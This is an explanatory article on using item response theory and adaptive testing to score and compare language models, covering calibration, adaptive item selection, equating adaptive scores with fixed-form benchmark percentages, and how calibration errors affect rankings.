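# Comparing and Auditing Adaptive Test Scores When Each AI Model Answers Different Questions

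## How two models can be scored on different questions

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one, and the test ends when the score is precise enough or the test reaches its question limit. Exams for people, including the GRE and GMAT, have used this method for decades. Researchers now apply it to language models, largely to save money. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that running one model through all of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 GPU hours or costs over $10,000 in fees.

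In testing, an item is a question together with its scoring rule. An adaptive test draws its items from a stock called the item bank, while a fixed form gives every test-taker the same items. Most AI benchmarks are fixed forms, and the usual score is the percentage of correct answers.

The percentage of items answered correctly can't be used to compare models that answered different items. An adaptive test chooses items that each model will get right about half the time, so a weak model and a strong one can both score near 50%. *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Hambleton and Jones, 1993) explains that scores that depend on a test's difficulty cannot rank people who took tests of very different difficulty. Ranking models requires a scale that doesn't depend on which items each one answered.

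### The scale

Item response theory (IRT) supplies such a scale. It is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability, written θ (theta), and a few properties of the item. The two-parameter version, 2PL for short, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer. The difficulty b is the ability at which that chance is 50%, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance, a model of ability 1 has 73%, and a model of ability −1 has 27%. With a = 2, the chances for abilities 1 and −1 become 88% and 12%.

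On multiple-choice items even a hopeless test-taker gets some answers right, so a three-parameter version (3PL) adds a floor c, the guessing parameter:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The chance at θ = b is now (1 + c)/2, which is 62.5% for a four-option item with c = 0.25. Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968), an early full treatment of these formulas, motivated the floor with a story in which the test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and added that the formula could fit even if the story were false. That is just as well for language models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, warn that the floor may come from a preference for certain answer letters, from the prompt format or from memorised items. (A trap for anyone who recomputes a score: Birnbaum's version has a constant D = 1.7 in front of a. An item with a = 1 under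 that convention has a = 1.7 in the formulas above.)

The formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted chances unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and so is the unit. The usual convention sets the average ability of a reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. As Zhuang and colleagues explain, an ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average. Interpreting the score any further requires knowing which models were in the group.

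The reference group is normally the calibration cohort, the models whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* explains this estimation, called calibration, by first assuming that the test-takers' abilities are known. An analyst sorts the test-takers into groups of equal ability, plots the share of each group that got the item right, and adjusts a and b until the curve fits the points as closely as possible. In practice the abilities are unknown, so the software has to estimate them along with the item parameters.

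### From answers to a score

Once the item parameters are fixed, scoring a new model is a problem with one unknown. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability under which the observed pattern of right and wrong answers is most probable. For the 2PL it lies where

Σ a(u − P) = 0

with u equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words, it is the ability at which the predicted number of correct answers, weighted by discrimination, matches the actual number.

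This has a consequence that trips people up. Accounts of IRT often suggest that a right answer to a hard item earns more than a right answer to an easy one. In the 2PL it does not, if the two items have equal discrimination and the set of items stays the same. The answers enter the estimate only through Σ au, and b does not appear in that sum. Difficulty matters through which items the model received, and in an adaptive test that is exactly what varies from model to model. (The 3PL is different: a right answer far above the model's ability counts for less, because it may be luck.)

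How much an answer narrows down the ability depends on the item's Fisher information, which for the 2PL is

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information peaks at a²/4, where a is its discrimination, when its difficulty b equals the model's ability θ. With a = 1, an item gives 0.25 when it matches the model's ability, 0.20 when it is one unit off and about 0.05 when it is three units off. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak. A guessing floor of 0.25 cuts the information at θ = b from 0.25a² to 0.15a².

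Information adds up across items, and the standard error, the stated typical size of the random error in the estimate, is

SE = 1 / √(total information)

So a standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11, which means at least 45 items with a = 1 or at least 12 with a = 2. The formula assumes that a and b are known exactly. Cheng and Yuan (2010) set out to correct this simplification in *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*.

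### The adaptive loop

With these pieces the test itself is short to describe.

1. Start from a provisional ability, usually 0, and give a first item.
2. Score the answer and re-estimate the ability from all answers so far.
3. Compute the information of every unused item at the new estimate, and give the most informative one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, either a fixed number of items or a target standard error.

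After one item, a model has got everything right or everything wrong, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is plus or minus infinity. Adaptive tests avoid this with a prior, an assumed distribution of abilities (typically normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that keeps the early estimates near the middle. Suppose the bank has an item with a = 1 at every difficulty, and the first item has difficulty 0. If the test takes the most probable ability under that prior, a right answer moves the estimate to about 0.40 and a wrong one moves it to about −0.40. Two models that differ only in their first answer therefore get second items whose difficulties are about 0.8 apart. A second right answer moves the estimate from 0.40 to 0.74.

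*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive test for medical benchmarking that starts with a random item. Two systems for general benchmarks show how much other design choices can vary.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) introduced Fluid Benchmarking in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted 2PL models to the public results of 102 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a separate ability scale for each of six benchmarks. They left out fine-tuned and merged models because clusters of near-copies could skew the calibration. The sample is small by the standards of human testing, where Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, puts the minimum for a 2PL calibration at about 250 responses per item. Priors on the item parameters partly compensate for the small sample.

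Each run of Fluid Benchmarking has a fixed length, which ranged from 10 to 500 items in the experiments. According to *Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025), every model starts with the same item, one of average difficulty, and then always gets the most informative item left. The system was first used to track models during training, when ability changes a great deal between the first and last checkpoints. In a side experiment, the test length depended on the standard error instead of being fixed. One model then needed around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway, which is a fair argument against giving every model the same number of items.

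ATLAS, Li and colleagues' system, makes the opposite choice on length. It uses the 3PL, and its calibration cohorts are far larger, from 3,467 to 4,680 models depending on the benchmark. Fitting a 3PL to thousands of items at once is slow, so the team split each bank into 6 to 50 subsets and calibrated each separately, which left each subset on its own scale. Linking, the step that puts separate calibrations on one scale, was easy here because every model had answered every item. The team shifted and stretched each subset's scale until the same models had the same average ability and spread on every subset.

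After the first item, an ATLAS test picks each item at random from the five most informative ones left. It stops when the standard error reaches a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. At the strictest target, 0.1, the average test length ranged from 41 items on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, to 89 on the science questions of ARC. Two models shared on average between 11% and 24% of their items. On WinoGrande, a pronoun-resolution benchmark, they shared about 13 items in tests of about 70.

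### Two models with no item in common

Suppose two models answer entirely different items, all with a discrimination of 1. Model A answers four items of difficulty −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and Model B answers four harder items of difficulty 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Each model gets two right, so both score 50%.

When the items have equal discriminations, a model's maximum-likelihood ability is the value at which its chances of answering the four items correctly add up to 2, the number it got right. Each model's item difficulties are evenly spaced, so this value is their midpoint, which is −0.25 for A and 1.75 for B. The estimate doesn't depend on which two items the model got right.

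| Difficulty of A's item | Difficulty of B's item | Chance of a right answer at the model's own estimate | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.218 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.246 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.218 |
| Total | | 2.00 | 0.928 |

Each standard error is 1/√0.928, or about 1.04.

B's estimate is 2.0 higher than A's, which is two standard deviations of the calibration cohort under the usual convention. Both estimates carry error, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.04² + 1.04²), or about 1.47, so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.9 to 4.9, so these eight answers do not rule out that A is the better model. If each model had answered sixteen items spread over the same difficulties, and again got half right, the gap would still be 2.0 but would be 2.7 standard errors.

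The scoring method also matters on a test this short. Using the most probable ability under a standard normal prior instead of maximum likelihood gives A a score of about −0.12 and B a score of 0.82. This shrinks the gap by more than half, with the same items and answers. The prior has less influence as the number of items grows, but scores from a short test are hard to interpret without knowing which method produced them.

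The 2.0 can also be translated back into answers. If the maximum-likelihood estimates are right, B would get about 3.5 of A's four items correct, and A would get about 0.5 of B's. Neither model answered the other's items, so the ranking is a prediction, and its accuracy depends on the IRT model used to make it.

### What the comparison assumes

The prediction depends on three assumptions. Hambleton and Jones call IRT models "strong" because real test data often fail to meet assumptions like these, and they think the sensible question is whether a model fits well enough to be useful.

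A single ability has to account for the answers to all the items. If A's four items were arithmetic and B's were history, the formulas would still return −0.25 and 1.75, but the difference would mean nothing. Hofmann and colleagues had this problem when they tried a single scale for all six of their benchmarks. Amber-6.7B gets worse during training on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but its estimated ability on the joint scale went up because the fit favoured the TruthfulQA items that moved with the general trend. They went back to one scale per benchmark. Scales with two to five abilities per benchmark did not consistently fit better than scales with one.

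The answers also have to be independent given ability, meaning that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one item should not help predict its answer to another. This allows the likelihood to be a product over items and the information to be a sum. Near-duplicate items violate this assumption. If B's four items were two questions, each asked in two wordings, they would provide about two items' worth of evidence, and B's standard error would be nearer 1.5 than 1.04. Li and colleagues checked for such dependence by subtracting the IRT prediction from each answer and correlating the residuals for each pair of items. The average correlation was close to zero on all five benchmarks, but between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs exceeded 0.20, a common warning level, and they suspect that those pairs share templates or topics. The low average is only mild reassurance about a particular adaptive test,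 because the test uses only a few dozen items and does not pick them at random.

Finally, the item parameters have to hold for both models. IRT has a similar property, called invariance. In the textbook's example, a group with abilities between −3 and −1 and another with abilities between +1 and +3 give the same estimates of an item's difficulty (−0.39) and discrimination (1.27), because the two groups' responses fall on different parts of the same curve. Invariance holds only if the item measures the same trait in both groups and the test suits the population they come from. Livingston, writing about people, calls it a big "if" whether test-takers will keep responding to an item as they did at calibration.

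This assumption matters most when comparing A and B. If each of B's items is one unit easier for B than the calibration states, perhaps because similar questions were in its training data, B's ability is 0.75 and its lead over A is 1.0. If the items are two units easier, the lead disappears. An error shared by all of B's item difficulties shifts B's score by the same amount, and it can't be detected from B's answers, which are two right out of four in every case.

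On a fixed form, a sceptic could compare A's and B's answers item by item. That isn't possible here because A and B answered different items. B's lead comes entirely from eight item difficulties that somebody estimated from other models' answers before A or B took the test. Zhuang and colleagues favour adaptive testing, but they expect people to worry most about whether such comparisons are fair. A's developer has to trust that B's items were as hard as the calibration estimated. Whoever publishes the two scores relies on the calibration and on the software that chose the items, and a reader usually has only the publisher's word for both. How much of this can somebody check, and who must trust what when two models share few items?

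## Comparing adaptive scores with fixed-form scores

Many models that get an adaptive score already have a published percentage on the full benchmark, and readers will want to compare the two. This comparison is also the easiest way to check an adaptive test, because it requires only the two scores. Exam boards made it repeatedly in the 1990s, when they introduced computer-adaptive versions of paper exams. Their studies explain much of what goes wrong when AI evaluators make the same comparison.

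### Whether the two versions should agree

Test designers disagreed about whether an adaptive test should match its paper version, and Wang and Kolen (2001) describe both positions in *Evaluating Comparability in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. Opponents argued that matching would lose the advantages of adaptive tests, which are meant to be more precise for the same testing time and can include question types that paper does not allow. Some also doubted that two such different tests could ever give matching scores. Supporters argued that having two reporting scales while both versions are in use would confuse everyone who relies on the scores. They also argued that exam boards have built so many services around their established scales that even a small change is risky.

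Wang and Kolen favour matching adaptive scores to paper scores whenever people will use the two interchangeably, but see no need for it if the adaptive version is going to replace the paper one. Similarly, an AI lab that tracks its own training runs with an adaptive test can ignore the old percentages, but a leaderboard that adds adaptive scores to a column of full-benchmark results has to match the two.

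According to Wang and Kolen, the usual standard is that the adaptive and paper versions of an exam should differ no more than two typical paper forms do. It is unreasonable to expect perfect agreement, because two paper forms of the same exam don't agree perfectly either.

### What interchangeable scores require

Psychometricians use "equating" only for the strictest kind of linking, which makes scores from two tests interchangeable for any purpose. DePascale and Gong list five requirements for it in *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"*. The two tests, X and Y, must measure the same thing and be equally reliable. The conversion from X to Y must be the exact reverse of the conversion from Y to X, and it must be the same whichever group of test-takers supplied the data. The remaining requirement, equity, is that it should not matter to a test-taker which test they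 take. DePascale and Gong add that real tests cannot fully meet any of the five.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord defined equity in 1980, and *The Goal of Equity within and between Computerized Adaptive Tests* (1997) describes it as test-takers being indifferent between two forms. In Wang and Kolen's formal version, people of the same ability must have the same distribution of scores on both tests, and this must hold at every ability level. They also give two weaker conditions that are easier to check. With s₁ and s₂ as the reported scores on the two tests, first-order equity requires equal average scores at each ability,

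E(s₁ | θ) = E(s₂ | θ)

and second-order equity requires an equal spread of scores,

σ(s₁ | θ) = σ(s₂ | θ)

Unequal precision is enough to violate equity, even if neither test is biased. Suppose a buyer accepts only models that score at least 1.0, and the standard error is 0.5 on the fixed form and 0.2 on the adaptive test. With normally distributed errors, a model whose true ability is 1.3 passes the fixed form 73% of the time and the adaptive test 93% of the time. For a model whose true ability is 0.7, the pass rates are 27% and 7%. The stronger model's developer will want the adaptive test and the weaker model's developer the fixed form, although each model's average score is the same on both.

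Strict equity is nearly useless as a target. In the smallest case, two tests have one item each, so the possible scores are 0 and 1, and a conversion can only relabel them. A model's chance of the higher score is given by the item's success curve, so the chances agree at every ability only if the two items have identical curves, and then no conversion is needed. Longer tests with measurement error likewise satisfy strict equity only if they are so alike that they hardly need equating.

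DePascale and Gong also warn against assuming that a test has been equated with others because its items come from a common IRT scale. Putting items on such a scale is usually only a first step towards equating. The mistake is easy to make with adaptive tests, which build a new form from the scale for every model. They treat the link between a short form and a long one as weaker than equating, so people can compare the scores but not treat them as interchangeable. The link between a 41-item adaptive test and the 5,600-item HellaSwag bank behind it fits this description.

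Since strict equity is out of reach, Wang and Kolen sort the practical checks into three groups.

The validity checks test whether both versions measure the same thing. An adaptive test can unintentionally cover a different mix of topics from its paper version, because difficulty varies by topic. In Wang and Kolen's simulation of the ACT mathematics test, a US college admissions exam, the adaptive algorithm first chose 30 items purely by information. Simulated students of ability −2 got about 12 pre-algebra items and no trigonometry items, while students of ability 2 got fewer than 3 pre-algebra items and almost 7 trigonometry items. The paper test's proportions would have given everyone 7 pre-algebra items and 2 trigonometry items. After Wang and Kolen added a rule that balances content, both groups came close to those proportions. Li and colleagues recommend content balancing for AI benchmarks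 too, although the procedure they describe for ATLAS selects items only by information.

The psychometric checks compare the scores themselves: first- and second-order equity, the overall distribution, reliability, and the share of test-takers above each cut score.

The third group covers the conditions of the comparison. For people, these include time limits, screen reading and whether test-takers can go back and change an answer. For language models, they include the prompt, the sampling settings and the code that marks the answers. If the full benchmark ran with worked examples in the prompt and the adaptive test ran without them, a difference between the scores can't be attributed to adaptive testing.

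### What happened when exams became adaptive

In *Deriving Comparable Scores for Computer Adaptive and Conventional Tests* (Eignor, 1993), just over 500 people took both a paper SAT and an adaptive prototype, with one group starting on paper and the other on the computer. Administrative problems left the two groups unequal, so Eignor could not pool them and instead equated scores within each group and averaged the results. The adaptive conversions were close to the paper ones overall, but differed by as much as 20 points in some parts of the scale.

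*The Introduction and Comparability of the Computer Adaptive GRE General Test* (Durso, Golub-Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared the adaptive version of the GRE, the US graduate admissions exam, with a fixed form that people also took on a computer, which removed the effect of reading from a screen from the comparison. It found the verbal and quantitative scores comparable. Wang and Kolen describe related GRE studies in which people took both the paper and adaptive versions. Verbal and quantitative scores again needed no adjustment, but the Analytic score did. Because comparability can differ between scores from the same exam, even with similar methods, an AI evaluator who has shown that an adaptive maths test matches its benchmark has learned little about whether an adaptive reading test does.

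Two test formats can also produce similar group results but differ in how consistently they score individuals. Gorham and Bontempo (1996), in *Repeater Patterns on NCLEX using CAT versus NCLEX using Paper-and-Pencil Testing*, looked at candidates who had failed the US nursing licence exam and took it again. The pass rate on the second attempt was 52.9% on paper and 52.8% on the adaptive version. But the average correlation between a candidate's scores on two attempts was 0.685 on paper and only 0.415 on the adaptive exam. Gorham and Bontempo expected the lower correlation because adaptive tests often stop early and so tend to have larger standard errors. The comparison is rough because the candidates came from different years, but the result is a good reason to distrust a claim of comparability that rests on averages.

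Wang and Kolen's ACT simulation is the most informative of these studies because it varied the parts of the test separately. They built a bank of 420 items from seven 60-item paper forms and simulated 400 tests at each of 17 ability levels. The adaptive test had 30 items, half as many as a paper form. They put all scores on the ACT's scale of 1 to 36.

| Version | Mean | Standard deviation | Scoring 18 or more | Scoring 20 or more |
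|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, scored by number correct | 20.66 | 4.80 | 71.2% | 53.4% |
| Adaptive, full bank | 20.33 | 4.61 | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Adaptive, half-bank A | 20.57 | 4.55 | 70.1% | 53.2% |
| Adaptive, half-bank B | 20.67 | 4.65 | 69.9% | 55.9% |

(The full-bank version in the table balanced content and let no item go to more than about 15% of test-takers. The half-bank versions had neither rule.)

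A score of 18 mattered at the time because the body that runs US college sports used it to decide whether first-year students could compete. Switching to the adaptive test would have made about 3.6% of all test-takers ineligible. Wang and Kolen cited this in reply to reviewers who complained that matching the two versions wastes the adaptive test's extra reliability. They agreed that it does, but thought the unfairness of not matching was worse.

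With no restrictions on its choice of items, the adaptive test estimated ability more accurately than the paper test at every level, with half as many questions. The paper test counted right answers, while the adaptive test estimated ability with IRT. The various adaptive versions had similar score distributions, and all differed from the number-correct paper scores. Wang and Kolen concluded that a large part of the incomparability may come from the switch to IRT scoring rather than from adaptive selection.

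One way around this is to score adaptive tests from the number of right answers instead of the usual ability estimate, a 1997 proposal by Martha Stocking that Wang and Kolen mention. A scorer can do this by finding the ability at which the expected number of right answers on the items given equals the actual number. In the two-model example in the previous section, where every item had the same discrimination, this gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. When discriminations differ, it is somewhat less precise than maximum likelihood, but it treats every right answer alike, as a percentage does.

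The GRE's scoring changed as well. Schaeffer, Bridgeman and colleagues (1998), in *Comparability of Paper-and-Pencil and Computer Adaptive Test Scores*, introduced "proportional scoring", under which people maximise their scores by carefully answering as many items as they can. Scores under a new rule need to be compared with paper test scores again, even when no item has changed.

### When the item bank changes

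An adaptive test's scores also have to stay comparable after its items change. Exam boards rotate item banks for security. AI evaluators will need to replace items that have leaked into training data, and will want to add harder ones.

Wang and Kolen made the half-banks in the table above by splitting the 420 items at random, so neither half was better by design. Even so, 53.2% of simulated students scored 20 or more with one half and 55.9% with the other. Wang and Kolen thought the scores might need a further adjustment before anyone reported them together. They also say that any significant change to an adaptive test's components, including the size of its bank and its rules for content and item exposure, can make the new scores incomparable with the old. The risk is greater for adaptive tests than for paper tests. A paper form usually goes through an equating study after assembly, which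 corrects errors in the item statistics, whereas an adaptive test uses those statistics directly.

Careful construction can make scores from different item banks comparable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions for Different Item Pools*, examined two licensing exams, each of which rotates four item banks built to common specifications. They simulated 1,000 tests at each of 81 ability levels for every bank. They also ran one bank twice with different random seeds to decide how large a difference would matter. The four banks differed from one another about as much as those two runs did, and the pass or fail decisions from any two banks agreed more than 90% of the time.

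This seed comparison takes little compute, and anyone with the item parameters can repeat it. However, the simulated answers came from the same parameters that the scoring used, so a bank full of wrongly calibrated items would pass easily. The simulation shows whether the banks would be comparable if their parameters were right, but only answers from real test-takers can show whether the parameters are right.

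### Converting an AI model's score

The percentage of adaptive items that a model got right is a misleading score for comparing models. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports results for 38 language models on a full bank of 2,815 medical questions and on an adaptive test that averaged 37 items. Qwen2.5-3B got 46.1% right on the full bank and 62.5% on the adaptive test, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B got 72.8% and 56.3%. Ranking by raw adaptive percentages would put the smaller model ahead. The ability estimates from the same adaptive tests rank the two correctly, at −0.24 for the 3B model and 0.84 for the 72B model.

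A usable percentage has to come from the ability estimate. For each item in the bank, the IRT formula gives the chance that a model of the estimated ability would answer correctly, and the average of those chances is the expected percentage. Li and colleagues use a refinement called p-IRT, which takes the actual answers for the items that the model has seen and predictions for the rest:

expected share correct = (right answers on items given + Σ P over items not given) / items in the bank

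In the earlier example, suppose the bank consists of the eight items that Models A and B answered between them. Each model got 2 of its own four items right, or 50%. Model A would be expected to get 0.53 of B's items right, for a total of 2.53 out of 8, or 32%. Model B would be expected to get 3.47 of A's items right, for a total of 5.47 out of 8, or 68%.

In a real bank, nearly all of the converted percentage is predicted. ATLAS used about 70 of the 1,045 items in its WinoGrande bank, so observed answers make up about 7% of the result and the fitted curves supply the other 93%. The bank also differs from the original benchmark, because Li and colleagues dropped items before calibration if more than 95% of models got them right or if they had little relation to the total score. A publisher should therefore state whether a reported percentage is for the remaining items or the original benchmark.

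The other route uses no curves for the conversion. It is the exam boards' method, and for AI it would run roughly as follows.

1. Choose models spread over the whole ability range, none of them from the calibration cohort.
2. Run both the full fixed form and the adaptive test on every model, with the same prompts, settings and marking code.
3. Link the two sets of scores. A linear link matches their means and standard deviations, y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X). An equipercentile link matches ranks, so that the adaptive score at the 80th percentile converts to the fixed-form score at the 80th percentile.
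4. Apply the link to models that played no part in step 3, and look at the average difference and the spread separately for weak, middling and strong models.
5. Compare these differences with the differences between two ordinary fixed forms drawn from the same benchmark.

Ordinary regression is the wrong tool for step 3 because it breaks the symmetry requirement. It predicts one score from the other and pulls the predictions towards the average, so converting a score to the other scale and back does not return the original number.

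Step 2 is easier for AI evaluators than it was for Eignor. As Li and colleagues note, language models don't tire or improve with practice, so the order of the two tests need not matter if each question gets a fresh context. Finding enough suitable models is harder, and a link may also go out of date. When Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC science questions on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in the converted percentage was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when they split the models at random.

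The medical study shows why step 4 requires more than an overall average. Its adaptive scores correlate with the full-bank ability estimates at 0.988, and the average difference is only −0.03. But in the published results for individual models, all seven of the strongest models scored higher on the adaptive test, by 0.19 on average, while the thirteen models ranked 19th to 31st all scored lower, by 0.17 on average. These errors nearly cancel in the overall average, but a user who compared a top model's adaptive score with a mid-ranked model's would overestimate the gap by more than a third of a standard deviation on average.

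The strongest models are hard to measure partly because the item bank has no questions difficult enough to match them. Its hardest item has a difficulty of 1.44, while the best models have abilities above 2. OpenAI's o1 needed 73 adaptive items and got 90% of them right, while some models of middling ability needed only 23.

The same study reports that the adaptive test exactly reproduced the full-bank ranking of all 38 models. This is unlikely to hold in general. The stopping rule allowed a standard error of 0.3, which makes the standard error of a difference between two models about 0.42. Of the 37 pairs of neighbours in the full-bank ranking, 20 are no more than 0.05 apart, so each of those pairs should come out in the right order only slightly more than half the time. The study attributes the result to clear gaps between models, but those gaps exist only between tiers. Another test of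 37 items should be expected to reorder neighbours within a tier.

### Separating item selection from scoring

Replacing a benchmark percentage with an adaptive score changes both which items the model answers and how its answers are scored. The ACT simulation suggests that the change in scoring may matter more. To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to hold either the items or the scoring method fixed.

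The medical study did this in simulation by scoring both adaptive and randomly chosen items with IRT. With 50 items, the typical error in estimated ability was 0.40 for adaptive selection and 0.51 for random selection. Reaching a standard error of 0.316 took an average of 58 items with adaptive selection and 89 with random selection. Adaptive selection alone therefore reduced the number of items by about a third. The study's headline saving of 98.7% compares the adaptive test with the complete bank, and a random sample would also have achieved most of it.

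On the real models, random selection underestimated ability by 0.13 on average and ranked o1 third instead of first. This was partly because the study's scoring used a prior centred on zero, which pulled strong models' estimates down, and random items gave too little information about those models to correct this fully. A scoring method without a prior would have removed much of that bias.

Li and colleagues compared ATLAS with 100 randomly chosen items on five benchmarks. The fifth is GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The table shows the average error relative to the full bank, in ability units and percentage points, with ATLAS using its strictest stopping rule.

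| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Ability error: adaptive | Ability error: 100 random | Percentage error: adaptive | Percentage error: 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

In ability units, the adaptive test matches or beats the random items on every benchmark while using fewer items. In percentage points, the random items do better on three of the five benchmarks, and much better on GSM8K. This is probably because adaptive selection favors the items most informative about ability, which are mostly close to the model's level in difficulty. Predicting the full percentage also requires good predictions for very easy and very hard items, which the adaptive test never gave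 the model. A random sample includes some of each.

On WinoGrande, the ordinary sampling formula implies that the plain percentage on 100 random items from the bank of 1,045 should miss the full percentage by no more than about 3.8 points on average. The IRT reconstruction from 100 random items missed by 4.9 points, though part of the excess could be due to an unlucky sample if every model got the same one. Extra adaptive items barely helped, with an error of 5.0 points at 32 items and 4.8 at 70. Since more answers didn't reduce the error, the likely source is the fitted curves. Switching from the 3PL to the simpler 2PL supports this, since it cut the WinoGrande error to 3.6 points with 51 items. On ARC, the same switch increased the error to 6.8 points with 135 items. A publisher who converts scores to percentages therefore needs to check both the conversion and the fit of the underlying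 IRT model on each benchmark.

The ability errors in the table also make the adaptive test look more accurate than it is, because agreement with full-bank ability is partly circular. Both estimates use the same item parameters, so if the calibration makes an item look harder than it is, a model that answers it correctly gets too much credit in both scores, and their agreement stays high. In ATLAS, the tests also used recorded leaderboard answers, so each adaptive score was based on a subset of the answers used to compute the full-bank score. The raw percentage on the full bank is a stricter comparison because it doesn't depend on the item parameters, and adaptive selection does less well on it.

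The choice of estimator for the reference score also affects the measured error. ATLAS scored its adaptive tests with one method and the full bank with another. When Li and colleagues rescored the full bank with the adaptive tests' method, leaving the adaptive scores unchanged, the HellaSwag error fell from 0.157 to 0.087. Almost half of the apparent error from using 41 items instead of 5,600 came from the difference between the two scoring methods, much as in the ACT simulation.

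### Whether ability is the better score

Li and colleagues go further and argue that ability should be the main score, with percentages as a supplement. Ordering models by ability instead of percentage moved 23% of them by more than ten places on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag. Both orderings used every item in the bank, so these changes came from the scoring and not from adaptive selection. Ten places is a short distance in a pool that Li and colleagues describe as more than 3,000 models, and the two scores still correlate at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag.

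In Li and colleagues' most striking example, two models both got 83.3% on WinoGrande but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher ability did better on hard items, and the other did better on easy ones. Difficulty alone earns no extra credit when both models have answered the same items. Under ATLAS's 3PL, with a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 0.94 if the item is two units below the model's ability and only 0.21 if it is two units above. The gap between 1.2 and 0.6 must therefore come from the harder items having higher discriminations, which Li and colleagues say they do.

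An item discriminates well if the models that got it right in the calibration cohort were mostly the ones that did well overall. Ability estimates weight these items more heavily, and whether that is appropriate depends on how the scores will be used. Someone choosing a model for a difficult research task may be happy with this weighting, but someone who needs a model that never fails simple requests might well prefer the model with an ability of 0.6.

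Abilities appear to give steadier rankings than percentages. Li and colleagues split each benchmark's items at random into two halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the two rankings correlated at 0.943 with percentages and 0.981 with abilities. On the other four benchmarks, the correlation was also higher with abilities, by 0.002 to 0.011. Some of this advantage is expected, because giving less weight to noisy items makes any score more repeatable. Steadiness alone also doesn't show that a score measures the right thing.

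The comparison across benchmarks is better evidence because the two tests in each pair share no items. Model rankings on college and high-school chemistry correlated at 0.439 when based on percentage scores and 0.904 when based on estimated abilities. For GSM8K and a set of elementary maths questions, the correlations were 0.504 and 0.738. These gains are large, but the evidence covers only two pairs of subjects and still compares one test with another.

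For 34 of its models, the medical study compared adaptive scores with the quality of open-ended answers to medical questions, as judged by two other language models, and found correlations of about 0.83 with each judge. This supports the adaptive test as a measure of medical knowledge. It doesn't show that ability scores are better than percentages, because the two scores put all 38 models in the same order on the full medical bank. The bank's discriminations hardly vary (their mean is 1.01 and their standard deviation is 0.08), so weighting by discrimination has almost no effect. A publisher with such a bank can report whichever score its readers understand. If discriminations vary widely, the choice of score can reorder models, and the reordering is only as trustworthy as the discriminations used as weights.

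## Checking the fitted model behind the scores

An error in the calibrated item difficulties can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. In the four-item example, where Models A and B had estimated abilities of −0.25 and 1.75, suppose the calibration listed each of B's items as 0.3 harder than it really is. B's score would be 0.3 too high, while A's would be unaffected. If both models had answered the same items, both scores would be 0.3 too high and the gap between them would not change.

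Random errors in difficulty mostly average out over a longer test. If each difficulty is off by about 0.3 in a random direction, the average over 40 items is typically off by only 0.05. But if all the hard items are off in the same direction, a longer test doesn't reduce the error, and the strong models' scores are off by the full amount because those models receive the hard items.

### The calibration cohort

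How well a calibration can measure an item's difficulty depends on how many models answered the item and how close their abilities are to it. If the analyst already knew the models' abilities and the item's discrimination a, the standard error of the difficulty would be

SE(b) = 1 / (a√ΣP(1 − P))

where the sum runs over the models in the cohort. The table applies this to an item with a = 1 and a cohort whose abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real errors are larger, because a calibration has to estimate everything at once.

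| Models in cohort | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 102 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 3,747 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Fluid Benchmarking used 102 models and ATLAS used 3,747 for the ARC science questions. The cohort of 192 comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. In every row the hardest items have the largest errors, because few models in the cohort are strong enough to provide much information about them.

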